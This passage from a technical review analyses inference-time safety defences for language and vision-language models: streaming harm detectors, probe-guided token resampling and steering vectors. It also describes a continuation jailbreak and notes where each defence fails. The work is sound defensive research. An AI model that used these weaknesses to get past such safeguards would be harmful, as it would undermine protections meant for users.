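where *p*ₜ is the predicted probability of harm at token *t*.

The assumption holds fairly well. Li, Wu and colleagues had another language model find the first harmful word in each answer, and that word fell within the first ten tokens in only 1.25% of cases.

Kelp also keeps a memory of the answer so far. At each token, it compresses the hidden state and uses it to form a candidate memory, **r̂**ₜ, then blends that with the old one:

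$$\mathbf{r}_t = (1-\mathbf{z}_t)\odot\mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{z}_t\odot\hat{\mathbf{r}}_t$$

The numbers in **z**ₜ lie between 0 and 1 and control how much of each memory entry to replace (⊙ means multiplying entry by entry). Strong evidence of harm can overwrite the memory at once, while ambiguous words barely change it. The starting memory comes from a summary of the prompt, and a small classifier converts each new memory into a risk score. The attachment has 20 million parameters in total, and the protected model stays unchanged.

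The training assumption matters as much as the memory. On answers to prompts from WildGuard, a text safety dataset, the memory with ordinary training reached an F1 of 84.3% when judged only at the last token. When any single token could flag the answer as harmful, F1 fell to 50.9%. Adding the special loss raised that score to 83.3%.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, drop the fixed assumption and let the detector revise its own labels. In the first round of training, every token of a harmful answer has a target of 1. For each later round, the method takes the risk curve that the detector predicted in the previous round and keeps only its rises. It then calculates what share of the total rise has occurred by token *t*:

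$$c_t = \frac{\sum_{j\le t}\max(p_j-p_{j-1},0)}{\sum_{j}\max(p_j-p_{j-1},0)}, \qquad q_t = \beta + (1-\beta)\,c_t$$

The new target is *q*ₜ, and β falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and then 0 over the five rounds. For example, a harmful four-token answer might have predicted risks of 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Half of the rise comes at the third token and half at the fourth, so *c* is 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. With β at 0.5 the targets become 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and with β at 0 they equal *c*. Tokens of harmless answers keep a target of 0.

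The revised targets greatly reduce the detector's false alarms, though it misses more unsafe answers. Wei and colleagues tested this on 1,000 answers to prompts from S-Eval, another text dataset. When trained with a target of 1 throughout, the detector raised 137 false alarms among 467 safe answers and missed 10 of the 533 unsafe ones. With the revised targets, it raised 38 false alarms and missed 31 unsafe answers. The procedure is somewhat circular, since the detector learns from its own earlier guesses, and no human labels confirm that its risk curve rises where the harm begins.

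The table compares the F1 scores that each group reports for its own detector when any single token can cause an answer to be flagged. The second column shows the F1 a detector would get by flagging every answer, calculated from the share of unsafe answers in each test set.

| Test set | Flag everything | Kelp | ADTGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-Eval (text) | 69.5 | 92.5 | 93.6 |
| WildGuard (text) | 28.3 | 83.3 | 85.9 |
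| MM-SafetyBench (images) | 71.0 | 80.2 | Not tested |
| FigStep (images) | 74.6 | 80.3 | Not tested |

The two perform similarly on text. Wei and colleagues report a wider gap, but their rerun of Kelp scored only 88.3 and 60.1 on the two text sets, well below Kelp's published results, and they used a different version of the underlying model. The results on images are disappointing. Kelp beats flagging every answer by nine points on MM-SafetyBench and six on FigStep, with just 200 test answers in each. The three rival streaming detectors in the same comparison scored 71.0 and 74.6, no better than flagging every answer.

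Both detectors are fast enough to run on every token. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer, Kelp added 0.42 milliseconds per token, or 1.9% of the total time. ADTGuard added 2.33 milliseconds, or 12.4%, though on different hardware.

F1 doesn't measure how much harmful text the user receives before the alarm, so an alarm on the last word counts the same as one on the first. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, a user asks for euphemistic ways to ridicule someone's weight. ADTGuard stops the answer at token 105 of 236, after the user has received the first four taunts.

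An alarm can also come too early. Fang and colleagues had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 answers and compared those positions with the alarms of three detectors. Qwen3Guard-Stream and SCM, which had learned from finer-grained labels, tended to fire before anything unsafe had appeared. NExT-Guard's alarms were closer to the human marks. It breaks the hidden states of an existing guard model into many narrow features and tracks the few dozen most associated with unsafe text, without training a classifier. The comparison did not include Kelp or ADTGuard.

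Neither detector can simply replace the probe in SafeSteer. Their scores rise with harm in the answer, so a defence would have to select for low scores. More importantly, Kelp learns to treat the first ten tokens of every answer as harmless, and ADTGuard's targets for the opening of a harmful answer can fall close to zero. Both should therefore help little in choosing between "To" and "I" at the first step, where SafeSteer's probe works best. A system could use the probe for the opening and a detector like Kelp for the rest of the answer, but both would need to be trained and calibrated.

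## Resampling the next token by probe score

The probe tends to score refusals above harmful openings, so a defence can use it to choose the next token. SafeSteer does this from the first token of the answer:

1. Take the *k* most probable next tokens as the candidate set.
2. Add each candidate to the answer as a separate branch and run it through the model, using the key-value cache.
3. Score each candidate's final-layer hidden state with the probe.
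4. Turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax and draw one token.
5. Keep the chosen branch, discard the others and repeat for a set number of steps, then return to ordinary sampling.

If *V*ₖ is the candidate set and *s*ᵥ is the score of candidate *v*, the chance of choosing *v* is

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{s_v}}{\sum_{u \in V_k} e^{s_u}}$$

The method uses the model's own probabilities only to choose which tokens enter the set. RDS, the earlier text-only defence, builds the same kind of set but always picks the candidate with the highest score.

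Suppose the model is about to answer the bomb question, and its three most likely first words are "Sure", "To" and "I'm". The numbers in this example are invented.

| Candidate | Model's probability | Probe score | SafeSteer's probability, *k* = 3 | SafeSteer's probability, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 70% | 0.5 | 6.9% | 42.6% |
| "To" | 25% | 0.8 | 9.3% | 57.4% |
| "I'm" | 5% | 3.0 | 83.8% | Not in the set |

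With three candidates, SafeSteer starts a refusal about 84% of the time and RDS always does. With two, neither method can start a refusal because both candidates are harmful openings. RDS always picks "To" and SafeSteer picks either one, so the probe changes the wording without making the answer safer.

Adding the same amount to every score leaves these percentages unchanged, so resampling doesn't depend on the probe's offset or on where it places the boundary between harmful and harmless. The spread of the scores matters a lot. Doubling all three would raise the chance of "I'm" to 98%, and halving them would lower it to 62%, although the probe would classify every request as before. Logistic regression makes the spread somewhat arbitrary, because when the training examples separate cleanly, the weights keep growing until a penalty or the end of training stops them. Two equally accurate probes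 can therefore give different levels of safety. A builder who samples from the scores should divide them by a temperature tuned on new requests. RDS doesn't need this because it uses only the order of the scores.

A candidate token's own hidden state may also give an unreliable score. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that in Llama, Mistral, Gemma and several other model families, the safety signal is concentrated in the markers that open the assistant's turn. When those markers are inserted partway through an answer, the signal is far clearer there than in the generated tokens. A system could add the markers after each candidate and score the hidden state there, but it would have to process several extra tokens per candidate.

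### RDS and its small predictive head

Scoring each candidate with a full pass takes a lot of compute over a long answer. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) reports that with *k* candidates at each of *L* steps, separate passes process on the order of *Lk* tokens, while a scorer that rates all candidates from one output layer processes about *L*. For a 128-token answer with 20 candidates per step, that is 2,560 tokens versus 128.

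RDS scores candidates throughout the answer, so it needs a cheaper way to get their hidden states. Zeng, Shang and colleagues took one from EAGLE, a method for speeding up generation. A small head, made of one fully connected layer and one decoder layer, predicts the state that each candidate would produce:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}_v = \text{Head}(\mathbf{h}_{t-1}, \mathbf{e}_v)$$

Here **h**ₜ₋₁ is the hidden state before the new token and **e**ᵥ is the candidate's embedding. The probe scores the predicted state, and each candidate passes through one decoder layer instead of several dozen.

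In ordinary speculative decoding, a small drafting component proposes tokens and the full model checks them. The equations for RDS don't include this check. Each prediction starts from the predicted state of the previously chosen token, so errors can accumulate.

The table shows the percentage of harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI test set that each text-only model complied with, and the average percentage of harmless requests it refused across two other test sets. SafeDecoding is the method that guards the first two tokens.

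| Model | Complied: no defence | Complied: SafeDecoding | Complied: RDS | Refused: no defence | Refused: SafeDecoding | Refused: RDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 89 | 21 | 16 | 2 | 34 | 0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 46 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 38 | 6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 31.5 | 6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 27 | 0 | 0 | 32.5 | 56 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 33 | 6 |

The paper reports an average refusal rate of 24% for SafeDecoding on Vicuna-7B, but the average of the two underlying rates, 4% and 64%, is 34%.

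RDS blocked slightly more harmful requests than SafeDecoding on the Vicuna models and refused far fewer harmless ones on all five models. The predictive head made RDS slightly less safe than full passes did. Replacing it with full passes lowered compliance with harmful requests from 16% to 12% on Vicuna-7B and from 4% to 2% on Vicuna-13B, but raised Vicuna-13B's average refusal of harmless requests from 6% to 11%.

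The comparison with the undefended models may overstate the benefit of RDS. Zeng, Shang and colleagues took five answers to each request, and their description suggests that they counted a model as complying if any of the five did. A model that complies 20% of the time would then be counted as complying with 67% of requests. RDS always takes the top-scoring token, so its five answers should be identical, which gives it only one chance to comply. The same effect could explain why RDS refused fewer harmless requests than the undefended Vicuna models, even though it favours refusal tokens. The harmless sets were also small. Most of the XSTest percentages are multiples of four, as they would be with 25 questions, so Vicuna-13B's improvement there from 20% to 12% may be a difference of only two questions.

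### A correction in the middle of a sentence

Resampling can correct an answer after a bad start. When a user asked for the best way of stealing a car, RDS produced a response that started like a compliant answer but became a warning: "The best way of stealing a car is not advisable". The response went on to say that car theft is illegal and dangerous. Presumably no refusal token was among the first candidates, or none scored highest, and "not" was the first available token that could make the answer safe.

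The answer is safe but clumsy. It later recommends "alternative ways to access a car without permission", and gives renting one as an example. Each token was plausible enough to enter the candidate set, but choosing among candidates by safety score doesn't ensure that the sentence makes sense.

The refusal counts above may also miss this kind of answer, because Zeng, Shang and colleagues identified refusals of harmless requests by matching stock phrases, and an answer can drift into declining without an "I'm sorry". RDS did handle one hard case well. When asked how to steal a car in the video game *Grand Theft Auto 4*, it warned that car theft is illegal and then explained how to do it in the game, while the four other defences shown refused.

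Zeng and colleagues describe the same gradual correction in SafeSteer. If the candidate set contains no safety disclaimer, the method can only make the answer less harmful step by step. This helps little if the first sentence already contains the dangerous detail.

### When no safe token is among the candidates

The method depends on having a refusal token among the candidates. *SafeDecoding* (2024) found that refusals such as "Sorry, I cannot" keep a non-zero probability even under jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). But in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, a token with non-zero probability can still rank far below the top five.

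The effect of resampling without the alignment vector can vary greatly between models. On generated pictures, it cut Qwen2.5-VL's rate of harmful answers from 23.04% to 3.11%, but LLaVA-1.5-7B's only from 38.65% to 36.61%. LLaVA refuses less readily, so its candidate sets probably contain fewer refusals, although a less accurate probe could also explain the result. Zeng and colleagues add the alignment vector partly to bring safe tokens into the candidate set.

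Raising *k* did not help when Zeng and colleagues varied it from 5 to 20 in steps of five; the defence worked best at small values. They attribute this to the Qwen models' existing safety training, which already puts safe tokens near the top. That explains why a small set is enough, but not why a larger one does worse.

The softmax may explain this. Suppose one refusal token scores 3.0 and every other candidate scores 0.5. With five candidates, the refusal has a 75% chance of being chosen. With 20, it has only a 39% chance, because there are more harmful openings, each with a small chance of being chosen. The drop is smaller if the extra candidates include other refusals. Always choosing the highest-scoring token avoids this dilution, but a larger set then gives RDS more odd tokens to choose from.

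A builder could also insert a refusal token into every candidate set. With *k* = 5, SafeSteer would sample that token about one time in six on a harmless request where the scores are about equal. Without a gate or some weight on the model's own probabilities, that rate would be unacceptable in a general assistant.

Resampling also can't help an overcautious model answer a harmless question if all its top candidates are refusals. This fits Llama-2-7B-Chat's results on XSTest, where the model refused 64% of the harmless questions both with and without RDS.

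### How many steps to protect

Protecting more steps, up to 20, added little safety in Zeng and colleagues' tests. The alignment vector may partly explain this if it stayed on throughout, since the vector alone also prevented most of Qwen2.5-VL's harmful answers.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with a different method in *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They adjust the logits of refusal tokens during the first few steps. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, extending the adjustment from two steps to about five improved safety judgements and reduced refusals of harmless requests. They settled on five because beyond that, safety improved little and unnecessary refusals began to increase.

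Five steps can still be too few for a refusal with a long preamble. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites a finding that the first refusal token typically appears within the first 20 tokens of a refusal. But SafeSteer's probe becomes less reliable as the answer goes on, so each additional step probably prevents less harm than the last, though it takes as much computation.

With five candidates and five protected steps, full passes process 20 tokens that the model will discard. Protecting every token of a 128-token answer would raise that to 512. Starting with five steps and a small *k* is reasonable, provided the builder also tests answers that turn harmful after the protected steps.

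### The cost to harmless answers

Zeng and colleagues rely on the top-*k* limit to keep the text fluent. The limit excludes absurd tokens, but it treats a near-certain token and a barely plausible one alike. On a harmless request, the probe's scores should differ little between candidates. If the scores are equal, the softmax gives each of the *k* tokens the same chance.

Suppose a user asks for a number on a chart, and the model assigns 97% to "56" and divides the rest among four wrong numbers. With *k* = 5 and equal probe scores, resampling picks "56" only 20% of the time. Resampling only the first few tokens doesn't solve this, because a short factual answer may be complete by then. The damage should be smaller for longer answers, since many openings are interchangeable.

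Ordinary sampling at a high temperature has the same problem in a milder form. In one test in *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models* (2025), the score for top-*k* sampling fell from about 86 at a temperature of 0.3 to between 63 and 74 at 1.5, depending on the settings.

The measured drop in answer quality under RDS is much smaller than this reasoning would predict. GPT-4 rated answers to harmless requests on a scale of 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness and clarity. RDS lowered the average from 4.49 to 4.38 on Vicuna-13B and from 4.63 to 4.42 on Llama-2. The drop could be modest because the candidate set is very small or because the scores happen to favour sensible tokens. However, *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups RDS with methods that reduce over-refusal but often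 make answers worse.

Part of the uncertainty is how SafeSteer selects its candidate tokens. The text describes a top-*k* set, but the equation samples the candidates from the model's distribution. If that means *k* independent draws, the two readings behave very differently. In the chart example, five draws would all be "56" about 86% of the time, so the model would usually still give that answer. In the bomb example, "I'm" would appear among five draws only 23% of the time, so the defence would usually have no refusal to choose. Anyone reproducing the method would need to settle which reading is right before comparing results.

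A safer design keeps the model's probabilities in the score. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, did this with a reward model, a separate network that rates text according to human preferences. They added its rating, multiplied by a weight *w*, to the language model's own output for each candidate. Applied to the probe, with log-probabilities as the model's output, the rule becomes

$$P(v) \propto p_v\, e^{w s_v}$$

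where *p*ᵥ is the model's probability for candidate *v*. When the scores are equal, the model's preferences survive intact. In the bomb example, "I'm" gets 37% with *w* = 1 and 87% with *w* = 2, so a larger weight can match SafeSteer's safety there without randomising harmless answers.

Khanov and colleagues found that answers stayed about as relevant to the prompt as before at weights of 0.5 and 1, but became less relevant at larger weights. The number of candidate tokens mattered less than in SafeSteer. Results were similar with 10 and 40 candidates, probably because unlikely tokens stayed unlikely.

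Keeping the model's probabilities doesn't guarantee good results either. Immune, a defence for multimodal models, combines them with a safety reward. *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu et al., 2026) adapted Immune to Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model that was already fairly safe. The model's average safety score fell from 86.56 to 82.32, and its average on general visual tasks from 67.85 to 61.90. Most of the safety loss came from AdvBench, a set of harmful text requests, where safe responses dropped from 99.62% to 77.88%. Safety improved on two of the image benchmarks. Ma and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and Immune might have done better with more tuning, but the result suggests that adding candidate scoring can harm a model that already refuses well.

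### Waiting for an alarm

Harmless answers also suffer less if the defence acts only when something looks wrong. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Aware Malicious Output Detection and Mitigation*, do this in a text-only method called FMM, whose authors include two who also worked on RDS and SafeSteer. FMM lets the model choose each token normally, then checks the hidden state at layer 15. If a detector flags the token, FMM discards it and generates it again while adding a refusal vector to the hidden states at layers 12 to 15:

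$$H' = H + \alpha\, \mathbf{v}_{\text{refusal}}$$

The vector is the average hidden state for requests the model refuses minus the average for those it answers, and α sets its strength. Adding the vector makes the replacement token more likely to be a refusal. Unlike resampling, this can produce a refusal token that was not among the original top candidates.

Dong and colleagues tested FMM against an attack in which a less safe model writes harmful text and the attacker asks the target model to continue it. Qwen2 responded to 72.5% of these requests without a defence and 18.5% with FMM. For Llama-2, the rate fell from 62.1% to 21.0%. On ordinary instructions, Qwen2's response rate dropped only from 96.0% to 94.7%. A reminder to behave responsibly worked better against the attack on Llama-2, reducing the response rate to 10%, but the model then answered just 23.5% of ordinary instructions,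 compared with 92% with FMM.

What sets off the detector's alarm is less clear. Dong and colleagues trained it on 150 harmful and 150 harmless requests, with no labelled answers. The similar probe in RDS is poor at judging individual answer tokens, but FMM's detector uses a middle layer, which may give a better signal than the final layer used in RDS. Alternatively, the detector may recognise a harmful request and trigger a refusal near the start of the answer, much like an input classifier. Comparing its alarms on refusals and harmful answers to the same request would help distinguish these explanations.

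When Dong and colleagues steered only the first flagged token, the response rate barely changed, so FMM checks and corrects throughout the answer. This result is compatible with SafeSteer's focus on the opening, because SafeSteer acts before the model has written anything harmful, whereas a correction made after an alarm has to counteract harmful text already in the context.

SafeRI, by Ma and colleagues, corrects the model after each alarm by activating a small set of extra trained weights for a fixed number of steps. Windows of four and eight steps gave nearly equal safety scores, 88.84 and 88.88, but the general score was lower with four steps (65.00) than with eight (67.64). With twelve steps, safety fell to 86.54, about the same as with no defence. It is unclear why a longer correction would remove the whole benefit, so it is better to test the window on each model than to copy the eight-step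 setting.

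## Adding an alignment vector to the hidden states

Resampling can only choose among tokens that already have a high probability, and on LLaVA this left most harmful answers to generated pictures uncorrected. SafeSteer's alignment vector is meant to bring refusal tokens into the candidate set by changing the hidden state from which the model computes its logits. The idea is reasonable, but the printed formula moves the hidden state in the wrong direction.

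### Building a vector from two sets of prompts

A steering vector usually starts as a difference of means. The builder runs two contrasting sets of prompts, *A* and *B*, through the model, records the hidden state at the last prompt position in some layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x\in A}\mathbf{h}(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\mathbf{h}(x)$$

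Adding **v** moves a hidden state from what is typical of *B* towards what is typical of *A*. The vector includes every consistent difference between the two sets, including any the builder doesn't want. The choice of sets therefore matters most, but the builder also has to choose a layer, a strength, the steps at which to add the vector, and a gate.

*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) provides part of the evidence for steering images towards text. It compares safe and unsafe requests containing pictures with text versions in which a caption replaces each picture. In the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, probes trained on the text versions were about 90% accurate on text but only about 60% accurate on requests with pictures. The probes mostly erred by classifying unsafe picture requests as safe, which they did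 for about 70% of those requests.

Zou and colleagues also compared the average shift from caption to picture with the direction from unsafe to safe text. The cosine similarity (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated) was above 0.7 for attacks that got a harmful answer and below 0.2 for attacks that the model refused. This correlation makes cancelling the shift worth trying, though it doesn't prove that the shift causes the harmful answers.

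### Working through SafeSteer's formula

Zeng and colleagues contrast generated pictures of harmful subjects (SD) with harmful questions in text beside a blank image (CB). They calculate

$$\boldsymbol{\mu} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{SD} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{CB}, \qquad \alpha = \lVert \mathbf{h}_0 - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{CB}\rVert, \qquad \bar{\mathbf{h}}_0 = \mathbf{h}_0 + \alpha\boldsymbol{\mu}$$

where **μ**_SD and **μ**_CB are the mean states for the two sets, **h**₀ is the new input's state after the prefill, and α sets the strength. The aim is to make a harmful picture register as harmful text does, so the state should move towards the text mean. But **μ** points from the text mean to the picture mean, and adding it does the opposite.

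A one-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose the text mean is 4, the picture mean is 1, and a new harmful picture gives a state of 1.5. The vector is then 1 − 4 = −3, and the strength is 2.5, the distance from 1.5 to 4.

| Version of the formula | Calculation | New state | Distance from text mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 1.5 + 2.5 × (−3) | −6 | 10 |
| Opposite sign | 1.5 + 2.5 × 3 | 9 | 5 |
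| Opposite sign, vector of length 1 | 1.5 + 2.5 × 1 | 4 | 0 |

Reversing the sign isn't enough, because the formula multiplies one distance by another, so doubling every hidden-state value would quadruple the move. Dividing the vector by its length fixes this, and the state then moves exactly to the text mean.

In a space of several thousand dimensions, even the corrected version reaches the text mean only if the input happens to lie on the line through the two means. If the vector points more than 60 degrees away from the straight path to the text mean, the state ends up farther from it than before. It is safer to move only as far as the vector makes progress. With **û** as the unit vector from the picture mean to the text mean, the rule is

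$$\bar{\mathbf{h}}_0 = \mathbf{h}_0 + \max\big(0,\ \hat{\mathbf{u}}\cdot(\boldsymbol{\mu}_{CB}-\mathbf{h}_0)\big)\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}$$

This also moves an input at 1.5 to 4. An input at 5, already past the text mean, stays there, whereas the corrected distance rule would move it to 6.

Neither version protects harmless requests from the gate's errors. Suppose the gate wrongly flags a harmless request at −2. The request is farther from the text mean than the harmful picture is, so it gets a stronger push and also lands on 4, where the model will probably refuse it. SafeSteer's strength adapts only to distance, and a clearly harmless request is far from harmful text.

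Zeng and colleagues report that the vector reduces harmful answers to pictures, which would be surprising if they had run the formula as printed. Their code may use the opposite sign, a unit vector or both. Alternatively, adding a very large vector in either direction might garble the answer so badly that the judge counts it as harmless. The paper doesn't link to any code that would settle this.

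The paper also refers to the means of "all hidden layers" but elsewhere uses the final layer to represent the inputs. It doesn't give the number of prompts behind each mean or name the classifier that acts as the gate, though this is presumably the probe. Anyone reproducing the method can at least check the vector's sign easily by scoring a few harmful pictures with the probe before and after adding the vector. The scores should rise, but the printed vector should lower them, because harmful pictures lie nearer the harmless requests than harmful text does.

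The contrast also mixes differences in wording and picture, since the text set pairs harmful wording with a blank picture, while the picture set pairs neutral wording with a harmful picture. Because refusals depend so much on wording, the corrected vector may work mainly by reproducing the effect of harmful words. That would still be useful, but it can at best make the model refuse harmful pictures as reliably as it refuses harmful text. Zeng and colleagues also warn that the vector may make a model less robust if the model's text safety is weaker than its visual safety.

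### Whether a change at prefill reaches later tokens

SafeSteer adds its vector once, after the prefill. How long the effect lasts depends on the layer.

Each layer computes its keys and values from the state that enters it, so the model has already written the whole key-value cache for the prompt by the time the final layer produces its output. Changing that output alters only the logits for the first token. The model then computes the second token from the first token and an unaltered cache. If SafeSteer does act on the final layer, the vector can affect later tokens only by influencing the choice of the first token.

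One word may be enough to produce a refusal, since an answer that begins with "I'm" often continues as one. But if resampling draws a different token, the later candidate sets will contain no more refusals than they would have without the vector.

A change in a middle layer lasts longer because the layers above compute their keys and values from the altered state, and every later token can attend to them. But the change affects only one position in the prompt and leaves hundreds of image tokens unchanged. To make the effect last, a builder can add the vector again at every decoding step.

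Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, steer the final layer for each of the first three answer tokens. Their defence was weaker with one token than with three, and using more than three made little difference. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of steering for longer, because the same setting also determines how many tokens the method uses to estimate risk.

### Other contrasts and gates

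CMRM, from Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, tries to cancel the effect of having an image at all. It compares the state for a text question alone, **h**_text, with the state for the same question beside a meaningless image, **h**_blank. The corrected state is

$$\mathbf{h}^{*} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha(\mathbf{h}_{\text{text}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{blank}})$$

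The difference can be computed separately for each input, which takes extra passes through the model, or from a whole dataset. CMRM applies it at the last prompt position in every layer and has no gate.

This paper also has a sign problem. It derives the formula above but later defines the vector as text minus image and subtracts it. With a text state of 4 and a blank-image state of 1, the derived formula moves an input from 1.5 to 4.5, while the later one moves it to −1.5. The plots show states moving towards the text cluster, so the experiments presumably used the right sign.

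CMRM made LLaVA-1.5-7B safer on VLSafe, a set of malicious text questions paired with harmless pictures. Without CMRM, the model gave unsafe answers to 61.53% of the questions with the picture and 1.91% without it. The dataset vector reduced the rate with pictures to 5.41%, and input-specific vectors reduced it to 3.15%. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell by about two points. Restricting the correction to layers 5 to 24 left 16.94% of answers unsafe, compared with 4.32% for correcting all 32 layers in the same test. Doubling the strength of the correction pushed the hidden states past the text cluster and made the answers worse.

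In VLSafe, however, the harm is in the text. The result shows that CMRM can restore a refusal that an irrelevant picture has weakened, but not that it would help with a picture of a bomb and a neutral question.

ShiftDC, the method of Zou and colleagues, addresses that case more directly. The model first captions the picture and processes a text version of the request. The shift from the text version to the original is **m** = **h**_image − **h**_caption. ShiftDC removes only the part of this shift that lies along **s**, the direction from unsafe to safe text:

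$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{image}} - \frac{\mathbf{m}\cdot\mathbf{s}}{\lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert^{2}}\,\mathbf{s}$$

Suppose a state has two coordinates, perceived harm and visual detail, with the captioned request at (4, 0) and the original at (1.5, 3). ShiftDC moves the original to (4, 3), which restores the perceived harm and keeps the visual detail. The length of **s** cancels out, so this formula doesn't have SafeSteer's scaling problem. In principle, it also needs no gate, because the state for a harmless picture with a harmless caption should hardly move.

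The method depends on the caption, so if the caption leaves out the bomb, the text version looks harmless. If the picture registers as more harmful than its caption, the formula pushes the state back towards the harmless side. Applying the correction only when **m**·**s** is positive would prevent this push.

On FigStep's typeset requests, ShiftDC reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's harmful answers from 62.4% to 8.5%. The drop was much smaller on MM-SafetyBench's generated pictures, from 45.4% to 38.0%. The model also complied with 49.2% of the text versions of those requests, so restoring its text-only refusals could help little. ShiftDC barely changed the MM-Vet score for visual skills (30.5 to 30.4), while ECSO, which relies on a caption alone, lowered it to 25.4. Zou and colleagues say ShiftDC adds two forward passes, but one of them has to generate the caption token by token.

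AutoSteer, from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models*, uses differences between toxic and safe prompts only to choose a layer. It selects the layer where those differences point most consistently in the same direction, then trains a small probe there. If the probe's estimate of toxicity reaches 0.5, AutoSteer changes the output embeddings, the vectors that the model compares with its last hidden state to get logits. A matrix *W*, trained to produce a standard refusal, determines the change. For a token with output embedding **e**ᵥ, the new logit is

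$$\mathbf{h}^{\top}(I+\varepsilon W)\mathbf{e}_v = (\mathbf{h}+\varepsilon W^{\top}\mathbf{h})^{\top}\mathbf{e}_v$$

The right-hand side shows that this is equivalent to adding a vector to the final hidden state at each decoding step, and that the vector depends on that state.

Chameleon is a model that processes image and text tokens in one network from the start. On toxic images with harmless text, steering every input reduced its attack success rate from 52.0% to 29.3%. With the gate, the rate fell only to 43.7%, because the probe missed many of the images. On LLaVA-OneVision, the gated version reduced the rate from 70.6% to zero, although *W* had been trained on other images from the same collection.

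The gate can also fire too often. Park and colleagues tested AutoSteer on LLaVA-1.5-7B with XSTest's harmless questions that sound alarming, and the refusal rate rose from 4.0% to 62.4%. AutoSteer is a rival to their own method, so they may not have tuned it as well, but such a large increase is hard to explain by tuning alone.

Raising the steering strength doesn't always make an answer safer. In one example from Wu and colleagues, a user asked how to steal skis unnoticed. A small amount of steering made the suggestions more detailed, a larger amount made the model change the subject, and the next step up brought back unsafe content before the model finally refused.

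Park and colleagues replace the yes-or-no gate with a continuous risk score. Their method began as Risk-adaptive Activation Steering and is now called MoRAS. The model writes one sentence describing anything safety-critical in the picture, then starts a trial answer to the request with that sentence and a safety instruction added. MoRAS compares the probabilities of the first three trial tokens with those of typical refusals and converts the similarity into a risk *r* between 0 and 1. The model then answers the original request, and for the first three tokens MoRAS changes the final state to

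$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + r(\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{refusal}}-\mathbf{h}) = (1-r)\mathbf{h} + r\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{refusal}}$$

where **μ**_refusal is the mean state at the same answer position for 50 harmful text requests. This can't overshoot. At *r* = 1 the state lands exactly on its target in any number of dimensions, and at *r* near 0 it hardly moves. At the top of the range, though, nothing of the input's own final state is left, so the method comes close to dictating "I'm sorry".

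On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average attack success rate across five benchmarks was 48.3% without a defence and 6.7% with MoRAS. When Park and colleagues replaced the input-specific vector with a fixed one pointing from harmless to harmful text, it rose to 16.7%. They conclude that the direction should depend on the input. The vector's length may matter just as much, because only the input-specific vector always has the right length to reach its target.

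Most of the safety gain seems to come from the rewritten request. Answering that request without steering gave the same 2.8% attack success rate on FigStep as the full method, but lowered the MM-Vet score from 30.5 to 28.6. Steering brought the score back to 30.5 because the final answer comes from the original request. Refusals on XSTest rose only from 4.0% to 7.2%.

| Method | Contrast | Strength | Where it acts | Gate |
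|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSteer | Harmful picture and harmful text | Distance to the text mean | Apparently the final layer, once | Input classified as harmful |
| CMRM | Text alone and text with a meaningless image | Fixed | Last prompt position, all layers | None |
| ShiftDC | Safe and unsafe text, with a caption as reference | Calculated for each input | Inside the network, before later layers run | None |
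| AutoSteer | Toxic and safe prompts, to choose the probe's layer | Fixed | Output embeddings, every step | Probe score of at least 0.5 |
| MoRAS | Current state and mean refusal state | Risk score | Final layer, first three tokens | Continuous |

### An audit with random vectors

Adding a large enough vector in any direction to the hidden states can change what a model writes, so a drop in harmful answers doesn't prove that the chosen direction matters. In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does by comparing the defences' vectors with random vectors of the same length. They used 15 model-layer pairs, with three layers from each of five models. The harmful requests came from 11 attack settings in FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and two other benchmarks.

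The audit covers five candidates:

- **Image-conditioning shift:** the average change in the hidden state when a harmless image accompanies a prompt.
- **Refusal direction:** the average difference between text prompts that the model refuses and those it answers. The paper calls this "CMRM-like".
- **Attack-specific shift:** the average shift for attack images minus the average shift for harmless ones. The paper calls this "ShiftDC-like".
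- **Instruction:** a sentence telling the model to ignore the image.
- **Random vector:** the control.

The labels are misleading. The published CMRM compares text with and without a meaningless image, so it is closest to the image-conditioning shift. The published ShiftDC calculates a separate correction for each input. The audit therefore ranks directions rather than the published defences, and it omits SafeSteer's contrast.

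The three directions share one rule. The method subtracts a unit vector, multiplied by the distance that a harmless image moves that particular prompt:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}(x) = \mathbf{h}(x) - \lVert\mathbf{h}_{\text{harmless image}}(x)-\mathbf{h}_{\text{text}}(x)\rVert\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}$$

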